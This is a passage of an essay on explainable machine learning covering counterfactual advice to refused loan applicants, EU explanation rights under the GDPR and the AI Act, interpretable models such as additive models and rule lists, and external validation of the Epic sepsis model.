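Barocas and colleagues identify several assumptions about people's lives that underlie this kind of advice. The most basic is that each feature corresponds to an action. An applicant who needs 500 euros more income might change jobs. If the model also counts length of employment, which the letter may not mention, the new job resets that to zero, and the lender may refuse her again although she followed the advice. If she waits for a pay rise instead, her length of employment grows in the meantime, and a smaller increase in income might be enough.

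A statistical distance can't measure how hard a change would be for a particular loan applicant. Paying off 5,000 euros of debt may be impossible for one applicant but easy for another who has savings. The lender also doesn't know what else an applicant is planning. Barocas and colleagues describe someone about to take a job with better health insurance, who would be worse off if they stayed in their current job to improve a credit model's prediction.

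Lenders retrain their models regularly, so advice on how to get a loan may be out of date by the time an applicant has followed it. Wachter and colleagues have proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that the lender must approve an applicant who makes the suggested change even if its model has changed. In some models, a change helps only up to a point. A model might score people with two to four years in a job above those with five or more, so an applicant who stays too long ends up worse off. Lenders also set the interest rate, so an applicant who follows the advice may be offered a loan only at a high rate.

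Wachter and colleagues deliberately left real-world causes out of their method. They argue that building an accurate causal model and explaining it to lay people would be extremely difficult, and that a person checking her file for wrong entries doesn't need one. This argument is good when the purpose is to find errors, but much weaker when the purpose is to give advice, because advice is useful only if the person can predict what will happen when she acts on it.

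To give better advice, a lender would have to learn about the applicant's health, family and plans, and she would lose some privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox. People tell their lawyers such things, but lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, and lenders generally have no such duty to applicants. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty for institutions that explain their decisions.

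### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American creditors were giving reasons for refusing credit long before anyone proposed counterfactual explanations for machine learning. Under the credit laws as Barocas and colleagues described them in 2019, a creditor that refuses someone must send an adverse-action notice with the principal reasons, in practice no more than four. The regulation's sample form includes "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The creditor must give its actual reasons but need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so someone whose notice cites only "length of residence" has to guess whether theirs was too short.

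Under the official interpretation of the rules, the creditor can find the reasons by identifying the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant, or furthest below those who only just passed. Neither method identifies the easiest way for the applicant to reach the cut-off. A lender that used SHAP to compare the hypothetical applicant with the average would name income first, because it accounts for 15 of her 25 missing points. The second lender's counterfactual would tell her to reduce her debt. That is useful if she wants to get the loan, but the notice is for applicants who want to know what counted against them.

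Ustun and colleagues propose adding to the notice a list of changes the person could realistically make. Such a list should not replace the reasons, because a search restricted to what people can change will never include race, sex or age. Barocas and colleagues warn that it could lead people to believe they controlled the outcome when they didn't. This is a particular worry for notices that an anti-discrimination law requires.

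### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22) that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains a binding right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that it did not. The court case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

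CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency claimed a trade secret and went to court. It had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged that decision in court. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges behind those values, plus a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the agency's answer.

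On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Its main purpose is to let people use their right under Article 22 to express their view and contest the decision. The Court held that they can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

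The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59 of the judgment), and that a system's complexity is no excuse for giving no explanation (paragraph 61). It added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62). This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court offered it only as one possible answer.

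A what-if statement such as "With a higher income you would have got the contract" might still leave someone in CK's position without grounds for a challenge, because it would not explain why the agency sent her a good score and the phone company a bad one. The Court required the agency to explain that difference, if the Vienna court confirmed that it existed. The word "actually" also suggests that a plausible post-hoc explanation would not be enough if the model worked differently, although the Court did not discuss post-hoc methods.

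The Court held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not decide this in advance, as an Austrian provision did by generally refusing access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court was interpreting the GDPR as it stood at the time, and an amendment to either article could change the right.

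### Article 86 of the AI Act

At many lenders and employers, a person makes the final decision after seeing a model's score, which can put the decision outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act reaches further, applying when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

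The start date of this right is less clear than it should be. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Those sections contain the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the duties of the companies that make and use them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026.

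A lender could reply that the right applies only to high-risk systems, and that Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, has been postponed. Article 86 would then be in force but cover nothing until December 2027. The plain reading, that Article 86 already applies, seems better, because it refers directly to the list in Annex III and legislators did not include it among the specific sections they postponed. But the lender's argument is serious enough that a court may have to settle it. Until then, a person refused by a fully automated system has a stronger claim under the GDPR, and the uncertainty mainly affects people whose cases a human decided with a model's help.

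### Leaks, gaming and selective reasons

Martens and colleagues warn that an explanation can do damage if it is unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, too revealing, unnecessary or cherry-picked, and they list seven possible harms.

| Harm | Example from Martens and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | A judge rejects a plea agreement because an explanation lists the defendant's unstable employment and criminal record, although the model predicts a low risk of reoffending |
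| Rejection of a useful system | A credit officer can't make sense of 20 SHAP values and ignores predictions that would have improved lending |
| Privacy breaches | A hospital technician requests repeated explanations for one patient, recognises a colleague and learns of a genetic condition |
| Leaked business secrets | A card company explains that it flags round amounts, and fraudsters stop using them |
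| Manipulation | A car maker blames an accident on the road and leaves out the slow brakes |
| Unfair decisions | A bank discards every explanation that reveals its use of gender |
| Wasted effort | A company explains 100 million card transactions a day at one cent each, mostly to customers who don't care |

These examples show how each harm could arise. Martens and colleagues give no figures for how often the harms occur, and they call for research on frequency and severity. Several of the examples concern explanations for staff, which an organisation could withhold without denying anything to the people affected.

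The privacy risk is greatest when a program uses a real person from the training data as the nearest approved case, because the explanation then describes her. Anyone who knows a few facts about her may recognise her and learn the rest. Inventing an artificial case, as Wachter and colleagues do, avoids this problem. Martens and colleagues also point to techniques that make explanations less precise or make each one fit several people, which they present as a start rather than a full solution.

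Explanations can also reveal the model itself. If the lender tells the applicant about both of her options, she can work out that it treats 100 euros of monthly income as equal to 1,000 euros of debt. If the model has only two features and a straight boundary, she then knows exactly where approval begins for anyone. Reconstructing a real model takes many more answers, but an interactive tool that lets people try out changes would supply them. Ustun and colleagues mention a German campaign to reconstruct the Schufa credit score from data that volunteers sent in. They suggest calculating how many explanations a rival would need to copy a model, to help lenders decide how many to release. A company may reasonably limit an open-ended tool for this reason, but sending one letter to one refused applicant poses little risk.

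There is a better answer to the objection that people will use explanations to game the model. An applicant told to reduce her debt could move it to a relative, and the lender would then approve someone no more likely to repay. Barocas and colleagues treat this as another case of a feature failing to match the action the lender had in mind. If the model used only features that directly affect repayment, following the advice would make her a better borrower, which the lender should welcome. Ustun and colleagues propose testing a model by comparing how hard it is to win approval by changing only those features with how hard it is when people can also change ones that are easy to manipulate, such as social media activity. A large gap would be a sign that the model rewards manipulation. Gaming is harder to prevent in fraud detection, because any explanation that helps an honest customer may also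 help a thief.

The most serious objection is that the organisation that made the decision also chooses the explanation, so it can give reasons selectively. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that truthfully tells a woman she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan, but hides that she would have got the loan as a man. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons, and finds that nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce sufficient ones. In the loan example, 500 euros more income is sufficient for approval but not necessary, since paying off debt would also work. When several changes would each be sufficient, a lender can choose to disclose only the least embarrassing one.

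Barocas and colleagues want the law to make organisations disclose how they generate their explanations, which would at least make it harder to switch methods from case to case. A lender could also send an applicant two lists. The first would give the features that counted most against her, including those she can't change, and the second would give the easiest changes she could make. Even honest lists would not reliably expose discrimination, because one applicant can't see how the lender treated everyone else. Wachter and colleagues accept that large-scale statistical analysis is likely to be better than explanations of single decisions at finding systematic bias.

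## The case for models simple enough to read

A lender can choose the least embarrassing explanation for a decision only because nobody outside can see its model. If the whole decision rule fitted on a page, an applicant or a regulator could check any stated reason against it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations should use readable models for decisions that seriously affect people, instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

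Her central argument starts from the objection that a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the model, so the organisation could use the explanation and discard the original. If the organisation still needs the original, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90 per cent of applicants is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and applicants can't tell which group they are in.

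This doesn't show that anyone should give up an opaque model, because a lender might reasonably accept imperfect explanations if the only readable alternative led to many more bad loans. Rudin therefore needs a second claim, that a readable model of about the same accuracy usually exists. She has worked on health care, criminal justice, electricity grids and credit, and reports that she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a black box. Most of the dispute is about this claim, which researchers can test.

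### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature, scored 0.77.

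Another method in the project learned if-then rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The method was trained to predict who died after treatment, whereas the hospitals wanted to know who would be in danger without it. If they had relied on the rule, they might have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had made them look safe.

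The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to fix it, for example by removing asthma from the features, but they worried about similar patterns nobody had found. Caruana and colleagues suggest that if pregnant women also received more intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. The project team chose logistic regression for use on patients, even though it was less accurate. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that the team could set to zero or make positive.

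### Reading an additive model

Logistic regression is easy to read but crude, because each feature must push the risk steadily up or steadily down. A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each feature a curve of any shape instead:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of the outcome, β₀ is a baseline, and fⱼ is the curve for feature xⱼ. The function g turns a probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which the contributions add up. To get a prediction, a reader finds the height of each curve at the patient's value, adds these heights to the baseline, and converts the total to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−total)).

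Caruana and colleagues trained such a model on 9,847 of the pneumonia patients from the 1990s. Its baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of death of about 10 per cent. The age curve is flat at −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If an 86-year-old's other features add up to zero, the total is −1.85 and the risk is about 14 per cent. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, which multiplies the odds of death by at least 2.7 and raises the risk to about 30 per cent or more.

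Separate curves can't represent interactions, so Caruana and colleagues added a few terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a reader can view as heat maps. Their program fits the curves first, then ranks all pairs of features by how much each pair reduces the remaining error. The pneumonia model has 46 features and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so it consists of 56 graphs. For the hypothetical loan applicant, such a model could show −10 for income, −5 for debt and another −10 for the combination. SHAP has to divide the combination's −10 between the two features.

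The asthma pattern appeared again, this time in a graph that showed asthma lowering the risk. A doctor can delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because each graph averages zero over the training patients, deleting one doesn't shift the average score. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had missed these patterns, which may have the same cause as the asthma pattern. The heart-rate curve looked so odd that the researchers checked the data and found no rates between 40 and 120. Apparently hospital staff had treated these rates as normal, and the records listed them as zero.

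Seeing the asthma problem is easier than fixing it. Deleting the graph makes the model treat asthmatic patients like otherwise similar patients without asthma, although their risk without hospital care is much higher. The records can't show how much higher, so a doctor has to supply the figure. The corrected model may also score worse on test data from the same hospitals, because the pattern was real there.

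A post-hoc method might well have exposed the asthma pattern in a neural network too. Rudin admits this about a similar case, in which a network that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays relied on the word "portable" in the image. The additive model's advantage is that its 56 graphs are the entire model, while a partial dependence plot of a neural network could hide a dangerous pattern in a small group.

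### Rule lists and COMPAS

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that applies decides the case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present a program called CORELS that learns such lists from data. From records in Broward County, Florida, it produced this model of whether a person will be arrested again within two years:

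1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The program looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS builds lists rule by rule and abandons a partial list once it can prove that no completion would beat the best list so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list made from the same conditions does better on the training data. Older programs that add one rule at a time offer no such proof, so when they do badly, a developer can't tell whether the program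 searched poorly or the problem needs a more complex model.

American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors, and its maker keeps the formula secret. On the Broward County data, Angelino and colleagues found that their rule list was right for 66.5 per cent of people in the test data, while COMPAS was right for 66.0 per cent.

This result reflects badly on COMPAS, but it is little evidence about the most powerful machine learning methods. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if the company published it. Random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, are a more useful comparison, and they did no better than rule lists either. All of the models were wrong about roughly one person in three, so it may be impossible to predict rearrest well from these data.

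Short models also prevent some practical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of those with three entries. A judge can see that the rule list ignores the seriousness of the current charge, but many judges may not know that COMPAS ignores it too. Keeping COMPAS's formula secret also prolongs arguments about bias. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to the COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race. Rudin replies that the scores may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Outsiders can't settle the question without the formula.

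### How much accuracy readability costs

Rudin explains why accurate, readable models should exist using the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best one. When data are limited, many different functions fit them almost equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin presents this as a likely theory, not a proof, and points out that very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data. The theory also suggests that accurate, readable models may be harder to find when there are more data, because more data rule out more candidates, possibly including the simple ones.

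Published comparisons on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a feature, fit this fairly well. The review *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) covers 143 papers and 430 datasets, and finds that neither kind of model consistently performs better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more features, but their advantage shrank over time. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and readability, though by that wording readable models can still be less accurate on some datasets.

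Neural networks are not the toughest competition on tabular data. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), gradient-boosted trees generally beat them. These models add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Caruana and colleagues included a boosted model, LogitBoost, in their comparison, which reports these AUCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
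|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs came first on one task and practically tied for first on the other. However, the neural network's earlier 0.09 lead over logistic regression was on a different dataset. On the pneumonia data used here, its lead had been only about 0.02, so there was a much smaller gap to close.

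In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports no difference in performance between readable and opaque entries. She also argues that contests on fixed data understate the value of reading a model. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1 per cent, while understanding the results and correcting the data improved it significantly.

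Some results favour opaque models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a test on 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks in which opaque collections of models were more accurate, though the loss of accuracy from choosing a readable model was limited. The newest opaque competitors are tabular foundation models, large networks that developers train in advance on many tables and then apply to new ones. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, a newsletter article, reports that the latest of these beat boosted trees and ordinary neural networks about 83 per cent of the time on a benchmark of classification tasks. A win rate does not show the margin, and the benchmark did not include additive models. Still, if the margins are large, the older comparisons will become less relevant. Developers of readable models have begun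 to use the same technique. *GAMformer* uses a network trained on artificial data to produce all the curves of an additive model in a single step.

For a loan model with a few dozen meaningful features, a readable model is probably only slightly less accurate than an opaque one, and may be just as accurate. Rudin suggests two laws. The stricter one would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. The milder one would make organisations that introduce opaque models report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem. The milder law is easy to defend, because it requires organisations to measure how much accuracy they would lose with a readable model before they claim that the loss is too great.

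Using readable models would take some extra work. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that search for the smallest possible model take significantly longer to train. Boosted additive models and methods that search for a short formula did best at predicting numbers. Readable models also need analysts who know the subject, and a company that sells predictions will find it hard to charge for a rule only a few lines long.

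### Where readability runs out

Photographs are harder because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin's answer is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training images. To identify a bird, it might match the head and throat to those of a particular sparrow. It then adds up the weighted similarities to reach a decision. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they started from. The comparisons they display are part of the calculation, but they don't show why the network treats two patches as similar.

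Language models currently have no readable equivalent. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer readable models where they are feasible, but accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for language models. Rudin is a co-author, so the two sides agree on this point.

Even an additive model can be too long to read. The one that Caruana and colleagues built to predict hospital readmission has 4,456 terms, so they sorted the terms by their effect on each patient and displayed the top six for three patients. The display resembles a feature attribution, except that its numbers come directly from the model instead of being estimated. A doctor can check individual graphs, but with thousands left unread, she can't be sure that none contains a rule like the asthma one. Researchers rejected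 the neural networks in the 1990s because of this same uncertainty.

Correlated features also make the curves harder to interpret. One of the three patients had been admitted 40 times, including 19 times in the last year, 10 in the last six months and 4 in the last three. Each count has its own curve, and they add 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to the patient's score. Together they triple the odds of readmission, so a doctor who looked at only one curve would badly underestimate the effect of frequent admissions. The way the model divides this effect among the four counts is also partly arbitrary, since it could shift weight from one to another and make nearly the same predictions. For the same reason, retraining the pneumonia model without asthma might not remove the pattern, because the curves for wheezing or chronic lung disease could absorb some of it.

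Whether a model is readable also depends on the reader. Sokol and Vogt object that the term has no widely accepted definition and that some supposedly readable models require technical and medical knowledge many users lack. A refused applicant could follow three rules, but probably not a page of log-odds curves. She may also want to know what to change, and LMU's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, notes that counterfactual explanations remain useful for readable models. The lender would still have to send her a letter, but its staff could check every statement in it against the model.

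Reading a model is least helpful when the target is wrong but the rules look sensible. The Broward County list predicts arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on what people do. Angelino and colleagues found that their list and COMPAS had similar racial gaps in error rates. They warn against using such lists to make policy, because the lists are not causal and leave out the consequences of correct and mistaken predictions of arrest. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors already knew, but a model that predicts arrests instead of crimes, or health costs instead of illness, may contain nothing that looks odd.

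## The case for relying on tests of results instead of explanations

A rule can look sensible and still be wrong, and in medicine such rules have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Doctors have also done well with treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Advocates of testing want to judge models as medicine judges drugs. They think doctors should use an opaque model if trials show that it helps patients, and shouldn't use a model that trials show doesn't help, even if it comes with a convincing explanation.

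*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) points out that many physicians know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. Physicians trust a drug because the US Food and Drug Administration has approved it and other experts keep examining it, and the paper argues that medical models can earn trust in the same way. It says post-hoc explanations provide "ersatz understanding", because the reasons given need not be the model's actual reasons, and it warns that doctors may become overconfident. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) also opposes requiring explanations for clinical use. It argues that rigorous validation is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations.

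On this view, the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk was dangerous only if hospitals used it to decide who could safely go home, because nobody had tested it for that decision. Models should therefore be approved for particular decisions, as drugs are approved for particular conditions.

### Held-out data and a second hospital

The easiest test to run uses held-out data, cases that the developers set aside before training. If a model has merely memorised its training cases, it will do worse on the held-out ones. But held-out cases come from the same records as the training cases and share their defects, so developers also need data from another site, where patients, staff and record-keeping differ.

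One example is a model for predicting sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Its developer, Epic Systems, supplies software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers treated a score of 6 or more as an alert and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

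The model's AUC was 0.63. It flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. Only 12 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. In an editorial on the study, Habib (2021) reports that 95 per cent of unflagged patients had no sepsis, compared with 93 per cent of all patients, so the absence of an alert also meant little. Most of the septic patients the model flagged received antibiotics in time anyway. Only 183 did not, so there were about 38 flagged stays for each patient the model might have helped.

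The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between the two AUCs to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Because the model also used antibiotics as a feature, it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Testing it on held-out data labelled the same way would not have exposed this.

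In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Epic added that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might have missed. The last point is fair, but the threshold can't explain the low AUC, which takes every threshold into account. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases.

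Epic also claimed that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, a logistic regression, which is one of the easier kinds to read. If the claim is true, hundreds of hospitals could read the model and still adopted it, and only an outside test revealed how badly it could perform.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees and let each hospital adjust the model to its own records. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that counts patients as having sepsis if their organ function worsens around the time staff order a culture to look for infection and give antibiotics. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the company as saying that this definition didn't exist when it developed the first model.

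*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions of the model on 227,091 visits to four health systems, with the threshold at each health system set so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
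| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, but the definition and the local adjustment changed along with the type of model, so the comparison doesn't show that opaque models predict sepsis better than readable ones. There were still many false alarms, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours.

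The threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The comparison with drugs is weakest here, because an aspirin tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on local patients and working habits. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good result elsewhere therefore gives a hospital reason to run its own test, but can't replace that test.

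Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan study.

### Running the model silently

In a silent test, a hospital runs the model on current patients and stores the predictions without showing them to anyone. The hospital can then check whether the data arrive in time, how much warning the model gives and how many alerts staff would face. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the sepsis model this way on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82 per cent of Sepsis-3 cases, typically 3.4 hours in advance. It also flagged 21 per cent of all visits,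 and only 11 per cent of the flags were correct.

Nobody saw the scores, so the scores couldn't influence which patients doctors tested and treated. In the 2026 comparison of the two versions, however, version 2 was already sending alerts, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that help to make a patient count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch.

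Dutta and colleagues also checked whether version 2's predictions only reflected doctors' existing suspicions. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall. It didn't fall when they excluded predictions made after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded predictions made after the first order for a lactate test, another sign that a doctor may suspect sepsis. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may therefore come from what staff have already noticed.

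A silent test can't show whether staff would act on the alerts or whether patients would benefit. It would also have missed the danger in the pneumonia model, because asthmatic patients would still have gone to intensive care and mostly survived, as the model predicted.

### Randomised trials

A hospital can test whether a model helps by randomly assigning patients to care with or without it. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects, so if their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, that is evidence that the model caused the difference.

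Comparing results before and after a model is introduced is less reliable. Dutta and colleagues discuss a study by Cull and colleagues, which found 44 per cent lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model. Staff watching for sepsis may also diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. If 20 of 100 sepsis patients used to die, and staff now recognise another 50 mild cases of whom 2 die, the death rate falls from 20 to about 15 per cent even though the same people die.

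MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of Epic's first model in its emergency department, with warnings going to pharmacists as well as clinicians. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes the study as independent of the company. Epic (2021) summarises the results as faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes, with no increase in harmful treatment such as excessive antibiotics or fluids. The model may therefore have helped patients in Cleveland even though it had predicted poorly in Michigan. But the trial tested the model together with the way its warnings were delivered, so some of the benefit may have come from involving the pharmacists.

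Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, noted that researchers had run only a handful of these trials and that studies of medical AI tended to measure substitutes for the outcomes patients care about. Babic and colleagues observed that year that the FDA had cleared most AI-based devices as substantially equivalent to ones already on the market, usually without requiring a clinical trial. The drug-trial argument is therefore much better as a proposal for how to test models than as a defence of the ones hospitals already use.

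Size is one reason for the shortage. For a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

If a model reduced the death rate from sepsis from 10 to 9 per cent, a trial would need about 13,500 sepsis patients in each group to detect the difference. The four health systems in the 2026 comparison had a total of 7,401 sepsis cases. Differences in how quickly patients receive antibiotics are usually much easier to detect, so it is tempting to measure those instead.

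A large enough trial could have revealed the asthma problem, but only by sending some asthmatic patients home and recording that more of them died. Doctors found the problem by reading the model, without harming anyone. This is a good reason to read a model before a trial when possible, even for someone who trusts only the trial to show whether the model works.

### Drift and differences between groups

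A trial result can go out of date because of drift, a change in a model's performance as patients, treatments or records change. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* describes an analysis by the health news outlet STAT, which found that a sepsis algorithm's predictive value dropped significantly as the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients.

A hospital can catch drift by recalculating the model's accuracy at regular intervals. Dutta and colleagues did this weekly and found no drift, but their study lasted less than six months. Monitoring is harder once staff act on the predictions. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, so a successful alert looks like a false alarm. Monitoring also detects a decline only after it has begun to affect patients. A lender would have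 to wait longer to detect one, since borrowers may take years to default.

A model with a good average result can also do poorly for some patients. In the Mass General Brigham test, 68 per cent of visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Sepsis was rare among them, so including them made the model's task easier. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, who were far more likely to have sepsis.

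Neither 2026 study found a clear disadvantage for any racial group. For Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues report an AUC of 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients. Such checks are less informative for small groups. The "multiracial or other" category contained only 36 sepsis cases, and the plausible range for its AUC ran from 0.85 to 0.94. The checks also depend on who counts as a case. Wong and colleagues note that their definition leaves out anyone with sepsis who was never treated for it. If doctors overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the missed patients would count as healthy, and a model that also missed them would be scored as correct.

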